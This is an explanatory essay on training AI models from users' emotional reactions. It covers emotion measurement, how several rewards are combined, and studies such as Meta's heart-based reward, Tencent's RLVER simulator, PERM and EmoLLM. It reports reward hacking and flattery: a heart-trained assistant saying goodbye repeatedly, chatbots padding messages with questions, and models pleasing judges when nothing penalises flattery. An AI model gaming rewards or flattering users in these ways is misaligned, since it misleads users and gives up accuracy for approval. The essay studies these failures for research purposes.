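Text is the most convenient source for measuring users' emotions because an assistant already has it. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared writers' emotion labels for their own posts with readers' labels, using 27 emotions plus "neutral". Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when the labels match no more often than chance and 1 when they match perfectly, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion and the kind of reader. The text often doesn't contain enough information to identify the writer's feeling. Replacing language models with human readers would probably not help, because the models did better on most emotions.

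This result may understate how accurately feelings can be inferred from follow-up messages to an assistant. Nam and colleagues, in the Google study described earlier, needed only five grades from very negative to very positive, which is easier than choosing among 27 emotions. A message such as "No, that's still broken" is also a direct response to the assistant's reply. Still, the study of posts is a reason to check inferred feelings against users' own reports before training on the inferences.

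Barrett and colleagues note that self-reports depend on people's beliefs about themselves and on their ability to put feelings into words, and that someone can have an emotion without being aware of it. There is also no better measure to check self-reports against, because no bodily measurement reliably distinguishes one emotion from another. The "accuracy" that a study reports for an emotion detector is therefore its agreement with somebody's judgement.

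Agreement between self-reports and other measures depends heavily on the emotion. *Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor*, which reviews research on a computer tutor, reports that students' self-reports matched facial-recognition software 75.6% of the time overall, but 84% for happiness and only 7% for surprise. Similar emotions, such as anger and frustration, counted as a match in the overall figure. Self-reports and skin conductance agreed 41% of the time. Agreement was more than 10% higher when students rated a feeling 5, the top rating, than when they rated it 3 or 4, which suggests that strong reactions are easier to measure than mild ones.

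Asking people after a task how they felt during it avoids interrupting them but relies on memory. People tend to judge a remembered experience mostly by its most intense moment and its ending, a pattern psychologists call the peak-end rule. A user who rates a long conversation at the end may therefore give a lot of weight to a warm goodbye.

Clicks avoid most of these difficulties, since there is no doubt whether someone clicked. But few users click, and the share who do may depend on the kind of reply. Ratings were rare in the Google study, and Meta's users seldom attached hearts. Suppose 1,000 people get a correct tax calculation and 700 are pleased, while another 1,000 get a cheerful pep talk and 500 are pleased. If 1% of the pleased tax users and 4% of the pleased pep-talk users click a heart, the calculation gets 7 hearts and the pep talk gets 20, so the reply that pleased fewer people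 looks almost three times as popular. These numbers are invented, but a developer who sees only the hearts can't rule out a similar distortion. Some people never click, including one commenter on the LessWrong post who avoids reactions partly so that nobody will read anything into a missing one.

### "More tense than before"

Researchers in affective computing, the field that builds software to detect and respond to emotion, often treat emotional reactions as comparisons, like pairwise preferences, rather than as ratings.

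Different people may use the same rating scale differently, and even one person may use it differently an hour later. *AffRankNet+* (Makantasis, 2021) cites psychometric studies which found that ratings of emotion don't follow an absolute, consistent scale, and argues that models trained to predict the exact numbers inherit the inconsistency. A comparison such as "more tense than a minute ago" only requires the person to remember the last minute.

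The mathematics is already familiar. If a model gives two moments the scores $p_1$ and $p_2$, the chance that the person felt more tense at the second is $\sigma(p_2 - p_1)$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with moments in place of replies. Moon, Melhart and colleagues (2026), in *PREFAB*, extend it to allow for "no change". Writing $d$ for the difference $p_2 - p_1$, their version is

$$P(\text{fell}) = \sigma(-1-d), \qquad P(\text{rose}) = 1 - \sigma(1-d)$$

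with the remaining probability going to "no change". When the scores are equal, the model gives a 46% chance of no change and 27% each to a rise and a fall. When the second score is higher by 2, the chance of a rise is 73%.

PREFAB is a method for recording how people felt while playing a video game without making them label every second. Moon and colleagues used data from more than 120 people who had played nine games and marked how their arousal rose and fell. They trained a model to predict, from three seconds of play and some facts about the player, whether arousal would rise, fall or stay level over the next second. For a new player, the model predicts an arousal curve and finds its turning points. The player then labels only short clips around those points, and the program fills in the rest with straight lines.

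To see whether comparisons helped, the researchers trained a second model with the same design to predict the level of arousal directly. The comparison model located turning points better in all nine games. The other model was trained to match exact values, so it reacted to every small change in its input and found turning points during long stretches when nothing happened.

In a further test, 25 people played a two-minute shooting game three times. They labelled one session in full, one using PREFAB's clips, and one using the clips with the option to preview each. Sixteen preferred the clips with previews, seven preferred labelling everything and two preferred the clips alone. With previews, people reported less mental and physical effort and more confidence than with full labelling, and they judged the finished curves about equally accurate. Labelling with previews didn't usually save time.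 The clips covered about 68% of each session, so watching and then labelling them could take 136% of the session's length.

PREFAB is good evidence that a model learns more about changes in feeling when it trains on changes. It is weaker evidence that people are more consistent when they compare than when they give absolute ratings, because every participant, including those in the original data, used a tool that recorded only relative changes. Support for that claim still comes from the older psychometric work. PREFAB's experiments also measured arousal in gamers, and annoyance with a chatbot may behave differently.

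Related papers treat small changes differently. *LaScA* (Pinitas and Maglogiannis, 2026) predicts whether valence and arousal rise or fall between consecutive three- or five-second windows of video. It drops pairs that differ by less than 10% or 20%, since disagreement among annotators could easily account for differences that small. This gives cleaner labels but fewer of them. PREFAB counts even a tiny rise as a rise, and uses "no change" only when the recorded level stayed exactly the same.

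Makantasis goes further and keeps the ratings. AffRankNet+ learns mainly from which of two film frames shows more arousal, but it is also trained to match the annotators' scores, with an adjustable weight on them. It ranked frames significantly better than a model trained on the comparisons alone, so the scores added useful information even if they were too unreliable to use by themselves.

A developer could apply the same idea to an assistant by asking "Which of these replies left you more frustrated?" or "Are you more or less frustrated than before you read this?" Either question would help separate frustration with the reply from frustration with the situation. The tenant was already angry with the landlord before the chat began, and asking about change removes some of that anger from the label. If two replies deliver the same bad news, the answer to which one felt worse mostly reflects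 how each delivered it.

Like pairwise preferences, reports of emotional change don't show how good or bad someone feels overall. PREFAB's annotation tool starts everyone at zero, whether they were calm or angry to begin with. A tenant who goes from furious to slightly less furious and one who goes from content to slightly happier could both answer "better than before", even though only the second has been well served.

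## How can several reactions be combined into one training objective?

Reinforcement learning makes some replies more likely and others less likely, so it needs a single ranking of replies. Even with perfect measurements of delight, annoyance and trust, a developer would still have to combine them. For example, if one reply is more informative and another is more delightful, the developer has to decide which ranks higher. They can use a formula that turns the values into a single score (scalarisation) or a rule for choosing between replies.

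### Weighted sums

The most common formula multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the cheese-seller rates each reply from 0 to 1 for delight, annoyance and feeling informed. Reply A, which points out the flaw, gets 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Reply B, which praises the plan, gets 0.9, 0.05 and 0.3. These values are invented. A developer who gives all three equal importance, and counts annoyance against a reply, uses the weights 1, −1 and 1:

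$$\text{A: } 0.2 - 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.50 \qquad \text{B: } 0.9 - 0.05 + 0.3 = 1.15$$

A developer who cares five times as much about feeling informed might use 0.2, −0.2 and 1:

$$\text{A: } 0.04 - 0.10 + 0.80 = 0.74 \qquad \text{B: } 0.18 - 0.01 + 0.30 = 0.47$$

With the same starting model and $\beta$ as in the earlier examples, the ideal trained model writes B about 665 times as often as A under the equal weights. Under the other weights, it writes A about 15 times as often as B.

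If feeling informed has a weight of 1 and the other two have weights of $w$ and $-w$, reply A wins whenever $w$ is below about 0.43. The developer can't work out the right $w$ from the reactions, because it depends on how much a customer's good mood is worth compared with useful information. Users make this judgement themselves when they give a thumbs up or down, but with separate values the developer makes it by choosing the weights. Meta did this when it set the weight on hearts in its assistant's reward, and Facebook did it when it decided how much each reaction counted.

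### Thresholds and conditions

A developer can also require a minimum score on one reaction and maximise another. If a reply must score at least 0.6 on feeling informed, only reply A qualifies, however delightful B is. The developer now makes the value judgement by choosing the threshold. At 0.3 both replies qualify and B wins on delight, and at 0.85 neither qualifies.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) takes this approach from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people often pursue one goal and settle for "good enough" on the rest. The researchers had a model write 20 replies to each test prompt and scored the replies for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the replies that scored −12 or higher to be harmless, so pushing the score much higher would have gained little.

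Their method, SITAlign, steers a model while it writes, without retraining it. It looks for the replies that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r_1] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[r_2] \geq \tau$$

where $r_1$ might be helpfulness, $r_2$ harmlessness and $\tau$ the threshold. To solve this, SITAlign puts a weight on $r_2$ that is zero when the model clears the threshold comfortably and positive when it would otherwise fall short. In effect, a threshold is a weight that adjusts to the situation. With GPT-4 as the judge, SITAlign beat an earlier weighted method on helpfulness by a margin of 22.3% in its rate of wins and ties. The threshold applies to the expected score, though, so an individual reply can still fall below it.

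Another option is to make one reward conditional on another. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that in a plain weighted sum, each component adds to the total regardless of the others. The model in that project could earn points for grounding, or relying on evidence, even when its answer was wrong. Likewise, reply B gets points for delight whether or not the cheese plan works.

Lowering the weight on the easier reward may not be enough. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models at Nvidia to solve maths problems correctly and keep their answers under a length limit. Brevity was much easier to learn, and one model earned nearly the full reward for length within about 100 training steps, while its correctness temporarily fell. With a larger model, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct worked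 better, raising accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of answers over the limit also rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

Pleasing a hopeful cheese-seller is probably also easier than analysing the business. A developer could count delight only if an annotator or an automatic check confirmed that the reply was accurate. B would then get no credit for its delight score of 0.9.

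### Different rewards for different prompts

Developers can also train separate reward models and use each for a different kind of prompt. An accuracy model might score replies about business plans, while a model trained on how comforted people felt might score replies to someone who is grieving. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) does something similar for image generators. It combines several rewards, uses the prompt to control which ones apply, and adds a veto to prevent reward hacking.

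Training for comfort on some prompts and accuracy on others avoids having to trade one against the other on every prompt, but someone still has to sort the prompts, and some belong in both groups. A recent widow who asks whether she can keep the house needs accurate legal information and some kindness, so the developer still has to choose how much weight to give each.

### Learning the weights from choices

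Instead of choosing weights, a developer can estimate them from pairwise preferences. If $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the lists of values for the two replies and $w$ is the list of weights, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(w \cdot (f_A - f_B)\right)$$

For the cheese-seller's replies, equal weights predict that 34% of people will choose A, while weights that favour information predict 57%. One pair isn't enough to determine three weights, but training on thousands of pairs can find the weights that best match people's choices.

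The learned weights depend on who makes the choices, so they reflect any bias in those choices. Excited sellers would produce a high weight on delight, and annotators whose guidelines stress accuracy would produce a high weight on information. The bias is easier to spot when the weights are explicit, because a developer can see that delight counts for twice as much as information, which an ordinary reward model wouldn't show.

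Weights that suit one group may also fail another. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, tested this with emotion scores. They trained a small classifier to detect five emotions in text, then used its anger and fear scores to label pairs of generated passages. During training, anger had a weight of 0.1 and fear 0.9. They then measured the models' rewards with mixtures ranging from all fear to all anger. Models trained in the ordinary way did well near the original mixture, but their reward fell steadily as the weights moved away from it. Versions designed to withstand changes in preferences lost less. The experiment scored emotions in the models' text rather than in readers, but a developer who combined users' reactions could run into the same problem.

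### What the separate values are still good for

Training may need a single score, but the developer can keep the values it combines and use them to work out why a reply scored badly, as with the three versions of reply A in the previous section. *LexReward* (2026) trains a separate reward model for each of three aspects of legal answers, so researchers can see which aspects improve and which still fall short. It then merges the three models into one for training.

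Separate values also let developers vary the weights with context, such as giving comfort more weight when someone is grieving. Developers can also limit a single dimension. One who is worried about flattery might stop counting delight above 0.5, but even a cap that sounds strict may not change which response wins. Under the equal weights, this one would lower B's score from 1.15 to 0.75, which still beats A's 0.50. A would win only if the cap were below 0.25.

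### How combined scores go wrong

A reward's influence on training may not match the weight a developer gives it. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) points out that when rewards have very different scales, the one that varies most dominates the sum. A common remedy is to rescale each reward so that all vary equally within a group of replies. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that rescaling before adding the rewards, instead of afterwards, raised a small model's accuracy at using software tools from 30.2% to 32.8%.

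Rescaling also changes the trade-off. If the group contains only the cheese-seller's two replies, rescaling makes the 0.7 gap in delight and the 0.5 gap in feeling informed the same size. Reply A then wins when $w$ is below 0.5, rather than below 0.43. So if a developer chose 0.45, rescaling would switch the assistant's training from flattering to informing.

When dimensions are correlated, a combined score can partly count the same thing twice. For example, delighted people are rarely annoyed, so rewarding delight overlaps with penalising annoyance. Suppose delight and annoyance have weights of 0.2 and −0.2 and a correlation of −0.8, and neither is correlated with feeling informed. After rescaling, delight counts as if its weight were $0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.36$.

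Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* by removing the overlap between rewards before adding them. With three or four rewards, their method raised the training reward by almost 4%, but it didn't improve accuracy on new problems. The correction can also train a model against one of its rewards. When two rewards have weights of 1 and 0.3, any correlation above 0.55 makes the smaller weight negative. In a maths experiment where the two rewards were almost identical, the model learned to avoid the required format, and its format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13. If trust had a weight of 0.3 and closely tracked feeling informed, the same correction could train an assistant to be less trusted. Dropping one of two overlapping dimensions may be safer.

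Some dimensions are also noisy and easy to inflate. An assistant might raise measured delight with a compliment or an exclamation mark, and it will learn such tricks during reinforcement learning if they work. A confident, detailed but wrong reply could also score 0.8 on feeling informed. Reply B would have passed a threshold on that feeling if it had included a convincing but false cost breakdown.

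An emotion's weight must be positive or negative, but for many emotions the right sign depends on the context. Sadness should count in a reply's favor if the user asked for a tragic short story, and probably against it if they asked for a joke. Weights that depend on the prompt can handle that case, but for the owner of the sick dog, the system also needs to know the prognosis. *EmoLLM* (2026) rewards improvement in a user's predicted emotional state and separately rewards factual and logical reliability. Without the second reward, false reassurance about the dog would score well.

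### Experiments with several kinds of feedback

Experiments on combining feedback have mostly left emotion out. In *2D-DPO*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether scoring several aspects of each sentence works better than giving one preference label per pair of replies. They had GPT-4o score every sentence for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity, then combined the scores using weights of 0.3, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Their method matches the best sentences of the chosen reply with the worst sentences of the rejected one, then applies a version of DPO to each match, using the weighted scores to control the size of the update.

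The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard, a test in which GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers.

| Training | Qwen2 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.1% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 29.4% | 25.9% |
| Sentence scores for helpfulness only | 29.8% | 26.7% |
| Sentence scores for all five aspects | 30.3% | 27.0% |

The extra aspects added 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, well within the margins of error of about 2 points. The difference was clearer on a Llama model with no earlier preference training, where the full method won 6.9% of comparisons against 3.7% for DPO. But Li and colleagues didn't test helpfulness alone on that model, so the gain may have come from scoring sentences separately. Safety, one of the five aspects, could add little because 99.6% of sentences in chosen replies and 98.5% in rejected ones got full marks for it.

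In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) combined six types of feedback instead of feedback on different qualities. The types were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of good and bad situations, and comparisons between such descriptions. The researchers simulated all six with a program and used them to train agents in ten environments, mostly simulated robots and driving tasks. Averaging the six reward models, one for each type, worked as well as the best single type for a robot called HalfCheetah, but no better than the average single type for another called Walker2d.

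None of this feedback was emotional, and all six types came from the same underlying reward, so they could differ in noise and detail but not in what they measured. Combining delight with accuracy is harder because the most delightful reply might not be the most accurate, even if both qualities are measured perfectly.

Developers also have to combine reactions from different people, even within one dimension. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to do this: a form of averaging, and a small neural network that could learn, for example, that one person was usually harsher than the rest. The researchers asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, with answers on a scale from −5 to 5. They then used answers from up to 20 people to predict how the other 19 had answered.

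When answers were reduced to positive or negative, the network hardly helped, needing about 17 people to match the average of 18 people's answers. It needed 44% fewer people than averaging on a five-point scale and 54% fewer on the full 11-point scale. With measures closer to those used for training reward models, the reductions were 29% and 36%. Some questions asked about feelings, such as how comfortable people felt discussing politics with relatives, but none asked for reactions to an assistant's replies. The method also relies on the same people answering many questions, which is easier for paid annotators than for users who react only occasionally.

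*Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi, 2026) included emotional reactions in an experiment on how children learn grammar. The researchers used transcripts of children talking with their caregivers to train separate reward models for different kinds of response, including warm ones such as "that's amazing!", requests for clarification such as "huh?", and replies that reused the child's sentence structure. They then trained very small language models with one reward model at a time.

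In models first trained on 1 million words, rewarding reused structure raised the chance that a sentence was grammatical by 7.7 percentage points, and rewarding the absence of a "huh?" raised it by 5.0. Rewarding warmth lowered it by 3.8 points and made the sentences longer. Caregivers presumably respond warmly to what a child is trying to say, whether or not the grammar is right. If the researchers had added the three responses into one score for "good reactions", rewarding warmth would have worked against grammar, and the total wouldn't have shown that warmth was the cause.

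## What happened when models were trained on emotional reactions?

### Smiles and laughter

In 2018, several years before ChatGPT, a group from MIT and Google tried to improve Sketch RNN, a program that draws simple pictures of things like cats and crabs, by training it on people's filmed reactions to its drawings. Their study, *Learning via social awareness* (Jaques, McCleary and colleagues, 2018), began with a pilot in which seven people rated 30 sketches in front of a webcam. Viewers tended to look amused or content when they rated a sketch highly (correlations with the rating of 0.55 and 0.58), and to look sad or appear to be concentrating when they rated it poorly (−0.41 and −0.58).

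The researchers then recorded 28 people looking at 334 sketches. Sketch RNN draws each picture from a list of 128 numbers. One network learned to predict viewers' expressions from those numbers, and another learned to adjust the numbers to produce more amusement and contentment and less sadness and concentration. In a blind test, new viewers preferred the adjusted program's sketches 2,843 times and the original's 1,770 times, or about 62% to 38%.

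That's a good result for so little data, especially since the reactions were noisy. Some people smiled at the idea of a computer drawing or at their own face on the screen, and one smiled broadly at a scribble. People also looked sadder the more sketches they had seen. But a smile is close to the goal when the product is a funny picture of a cat. An assistant trained on facial expressions could learn to stop people concentrating, which would make it much less useful.

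A year later, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, tried something similar with chatbots. They collected 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 bots, then scored each exchange for signs that the person was enjoying it. The signs included positive sentiment, longer messages and laughter, which they measured by counting "ha"s. They also rewarded the bots for asking questions.

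Bots trained only to maximise this reward asked a question in every message and made each message as long as the system allowed, with garbled phrases such as "where did you say to me?" Adding a penalty for drifting from the starting model, like the one developers use today, made their English readable again. The bots then became more polite and cheerful, and people reacted to them more positively than to the starting model, but didn't rate the quality of the conversations any higher.

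### Hearts at Meta

Meta tried this on a much larger scale in 2025, using the hearts that people attach to its assistant's replies. Only about 0.1% of replies get one, often when people are bonding with the assistant, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing. Many hearts come at the end of a conversation.

Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts best predicted whether new users would stay. They compared new users' first-day feedback with whether those users were still active in the second week, controlling for factors such as the number of prompts sent. An increase of 10 percentage points in a user's rate of hearts went with 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase went with 5% higher odds for thumbs up and 7% lower odds for thumbs down, so a thumbs down was nearly as informative as a heart. People who already like chatbots are probably more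 likely to send hearts and to come back, in which case earning more hearts wouldn't necessarily make users stay.

The team trained a reward model on a million replies, 100,000 of them with hearts, so that hearts made up 10% of the examples instead of 0.1%. The model read up to ten turns of conversation and estimated the probability $p$ that the latest reply would get a heart. For each example, the penalty was

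$$\mathcal{L} = -S \ln p - (1-S)\ln(1-p)$$

where $S$ is 1 if the user sent a heart and 0 if not. A reply that the user liked but didn't react to therefore counts the same as one they hated. Adding extra hearts raises the estimated odds of a heart about 111 times, from 1 in 999 to 1 in 9, but it shouldn't change which replies score higher.

On new conversations, the reward model scored a reply with a heart above one without a heart about 85% of the time. It was even better at predicting how users would respond to an assistant overall. The researchers had ten candidate versions of Meta's assistant answer the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each version's average score with the change in hearts when real users tried it. The correlation was 0.95, which is impressive even with only ten versions. However, none of those versions had been trained to earn hearts, and a score can stop predicting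 well once a model is trained to raise it.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of an assistant based on Llama 3 70B. All three used weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, but the weight for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For each prompt, the assistant wrote four replies and training favoured the highest-scoring one. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model didn't score the replies selected for hearts.

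Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users. The first and last rows of this table come from that live use or from the assistants' output, and the middle rows come from tests on fixed sets of prompts.

| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
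| Safety violations on hostile prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase in hearts is well established. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 187 extra hearts per million replies. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one enthusiastic user can send dozens of prompts. Even the 28% increase is only 280 extra hearts per million replies. Training changed the assistant's tone for everyone, including the great majority who never sent a heart, and hearts don't measure what those people thought of the change.

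Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages of a reward score are hard to interpret because the zero point is arbitrary. The gaps between scores are more informative because the helpfulness model was built on the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts them into preference rates. A gap of 0.25 means that annotators would choose the original assistant's reply over the most heart-seeking one's about 56% of the time. They would choose it over the milder version's about 52% of the time. The loss was therefore real but small, at least as far as the helpfulness model could measure it.

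Replies changed mostly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. Their average length changed by only 1–2%. When a user expressed gratitude, the original assistant wrote "No worries, take care!", while the milder heart-trained version wished them "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

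The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, and Meta concluded that it was probably only useful for improving tone or style. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely react with a heart when an assistant refuses their request. Filtering unsafe examples out of the training data made little difference, so the team left them in and relied on the separate safety reward.

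The strangest effect was that the assistant learned to say goodbye, even though doing so doesn't make anyone satisfied. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often send one as they leave. The version with a weight of 0.3 said goodbye turn after turn when given gibberish.

Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in that version, since the milder one didn't repeat itself. This seems too lenient, because "bye" became nearly three times as common in the milder version, and in one of the paper's examples it answered a greeting with "Hello! It was nice chatting with you." Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Some follow-up questions are filler, such as "How can I help you further?", but one like "Does your $30 price cover shipping?" might save the cheese-seller's business.

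The paper suggests rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness, which should allow a goodbye where one is appropriate and discourage it elsewhere. It doesn't report whether users who saw the more affectionate assistants were more likely to come back, even though that was a major reason for choosing hearts.

### A simulated friend

Users give a heart reaction to a single reply, but comforting someone can take a whole conversation. Tencent's RLVER trains on whole conversations with simulated users. The simulator comes from SAGE, an earlier Tencent project designed to test how well assistants support people (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025, *Sentient Agent as a Judge*).

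Each simulated user has a detailed backstory about something that has gone wrong and a hidden intention, such as wanting someone to listen. The backstory includes notes on which replies will fit that intention and improve the user's mood, and which will worsen it. After each reply, a language model infers what the assistant was trying to convey, whether this fits the hidden intention, what the user is thinking and how the user feels about the reply. It then changes the mood score by up to 10 points in either direction. A second prompt, which includes the new mood, is used to generate the user's next message. The user says thank you and leaves if the score reaches 100, and gives up if it falls to 0.

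Wang and colleagues turned this test into a training environment with 500 scenarios and kept another 100 for testing. The reward was the user's final mood. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, with two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. With each algorithm, they trained one version that wrote out its reasoning before replying and one that didn't.

In the table, a failed conversation is one that ended with a mood below 10.

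| Training | Average final mood | Failed conversations | Mood after casual chat | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 76% | 37.8 | 77.8% | 26.7% |
| PPO | 61.7 | 23% | 53.4 | 76.2% | 33.3% |
| PPO with thinking | 79.2 | 9% | 62.1 | 76.6% | 28.0% |
| GRPO | 68.3 | 10% | 49.2 | 77.4% | 30.0% |
| GRPO with thinking | 72.0 | 10% | 53.0 | 75.2% | 29.3% |

The best version nearly matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model that scored 82.4. The trained model's advantage carried over only partly to casual chat, which wasn't in its training: it scored 62.1 against Gemini's 83.3, and 30% of its conversations still failed. Its maths and coding scores barely changed, and the share of precise instructions it followed fell slightly, from 70.4% to 68.6%. None of the tests measured whether the model gave upset people true or sensible advice.

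The model learned to praise people and respond to feelings they hadn't stated directly, and it still rarely gave advice. On a scale from −5 (focused on solutions) to +5 (focused on empathy), the untrained model scored well below zero and the best version scored 4.08. Much of this was probably an improvement, because someone who wants to talk about a break-up doesn't usually want a numbered list. The PPO version that didn't write out its thoughts instead became best at offering practical suggestions.

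The scenarios also determine what counts as good support. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user believes they did nothing wrong and wants the assistant to agree. In another 57, they want sincere praise for something they did. So in about a quarter of the scenarios, the simulated user wants agreement or praise, and no part of the reward measures whether it is deserved. But half of the scenarios call for advice, analysis or help with self-reflection, and simply agreeing with the user should be less successful in those.

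### How verifiable is a simulated mood?

RLVER stands for "reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards". In mathematics, a reward is verifiable if a program can compare the model's answer with the correct one. Wang and colleagues use the word for a simulated user's mood score, which a language model produces through a fixed series of reasoning steps, with written reasons for each change. A developer can read those reasons to see why the score fell, but there is no correct score to compare it with, because the simulated user has no feelings apart from the ones the language model writes down.

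The same simulator, running on DeepSeek-V3, supplied both the training reward and the main test scores. The rise from 13.3 to 79.2 therefore shows that the assistant learned to score well with this simulator, including in scenarios it hadn't seen. The best model's score fell to 59.6 on a stricter version of the simulator that expressed its simulated feelings less openly. A model trained on the strict version scored even lower on that test, at 44.7, perhaps because it succeeded too rarely during training to learn what worked.

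Wang and colleagues cite the simulator's correlation with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about the quality of relationships, especially in counselling, as evidence that the simulator is realistic. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82. However, the questionnaire was filled in by DeepSeek-V3, not by counselling clients, based on the simulated users' inner thoughts, which the model had also written. A second correlation, 0.79 with the quality of the conversation, used the same model as judge. These high correlations are much less surprising given that one model produced both sets of numbers.

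In a more convincing check, Zhang and colleagues ran the simulator on four different language models and got similar rankings of ten assistants each time, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. The results are therefore less likely to depend on a quirk of DeepSeek-V3, though language models may share some quirks.

They also gave four people the information the simulator had at 100 points in conversations, and asked whether the user's mood should rise or fall at each point. The people agreed with the simulator 85.3% of the time on average, and with one another 78.5% of the time. This is the best evidence that the simulator is realistic, but it covers only the direction of the change, not its size. The four people were also guessing how somebody else would feel, which outsiders often get wrong. Neither paper compares the simulated moods with those of real people living through similar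 events.

A test by another group suggests that much of RLVER's improvement was specific to its simulator. In *PERM*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested the released RLVER model on EQ-Bench3, which uses language models to judge emotional intelligence. The model scored 61.8 out of 100, compared with 60.1 before RLVER training. A gain of 66 points on one test and less than 2 on another is a big difference, even though the tests use different scales and measure different things.

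### Adding other judges

PERM itself is an attempt to reward more than the user's reaction. It draws on a psychological theory in which one person understands another's feelings, expresses that understanding, and the other person then feels understood. The assistant writes a private analysis of the user's situation and then a reply. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, scores the analysis for understanding and the reply for how well it expresses empathy. It also takes the user's side and scores how supported they would feel. A further "bystander" score marks replies down if they are repetitive, inaccurate or flattering. The total reward is

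$$r = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{r_{\text{understanding}}} + \dfrac{1}{r_{\text{expression}}} + \dfrac{1}{r_{\text{reception}}}} + 0.5\,(r_{\text{bystander}} - 1)$$

with each score between 0 and 1. The first term is a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.42, while their ordinary average is 0.67. An assistant therefore can't make up for misunderstanding someone by sounding very warm. The second term subtracts up to half a point for a bad bystander score.

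Training on this reward raised the model's EQ-Bench3 score from 60.1 to 66.6. The model scored 62.3 when the researchers removed the score for understanding from the reward, and 65.6 when they instead removed the simulated user's reaction. In this experiment, at least, rewarding the assistant for understanding the user mattered more than rewarding it for making the user feel supported.

More worryingly, removing the bystander raised the model's score for warmth from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20 but lowered its score for practical emotional intelligence from 13.4 to 12.5. These differences are small, but they are in the direction one would expect if a model learns to please its judge when nothing penalises flattery.

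In a blind study, 68 participants also found PERM's replies more empathetic than the untrained model's 62.5% of the time on everyday conversations and 68.8% of the time on EQ-Bench3's harder scenarios. But PERM trained on single replies, so it didn't learn from how a conversation develops.

*EmoLLM* goes further in that direction by training the model to predict how its reply will change the user's needs, judgements and emotions. Another language model scores how plausible the prediction is, and the reward also depends on the emotional course of the whole conversation and the reliability of the facts. Before replying, the model can write down the facts, the user's needs, how the user probably sees the situation, what they feel and what strategy to use.

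Predicting further ahead should catch replies that feel good now and cause trouble later. The paper proves that if a model looks $n$ steps ahead, ignoring everything after that changes the estimated value of a reply by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} R_{\max}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one step and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is how much each further step counts relative to the one before. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, looking three steps ahead instead of one lowers this limit only from 9 to about 7.3 times the maximum reward. The proof also leaves out errors in the predictions, which build up with each step. In practice, three steps worked best. That might catch a user's irritation a few messages later, but it won't catch the cheese-seller's losses a month later.

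*EmoLLM*'s results on accuracy are more encouraging. In medical conversations, the original model's factual accuracy was 87.5%. It fell to 76.1% after the model learned from examples to reason about emotions, then rose to 91.9% after reinforcement learning. Three other kinds of conversation followed the same pattern. Emotional training evidently doesn't have to make a model less accurate if the reward also covers accuracy. However, the users in these tests were simulated, and language models did most of the judging.

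*EmoLLM* also compares its method with RLVER and PERM. On everyday emotional conversations, *EmoLLM* succeeded 92.1% of the time, RLVER 91.1% and PERM 91.8%, compared with 88.7% for the model they all started from. *EmoLLM* did much better than the other two on conversations based on academic peer reviews, with 96.2% against 86.6% for RLVER and 88.3% for PERM. A researcher with a rejected paper presumably needs to know what was wrong with it, and sympathy alone does little to explain that.

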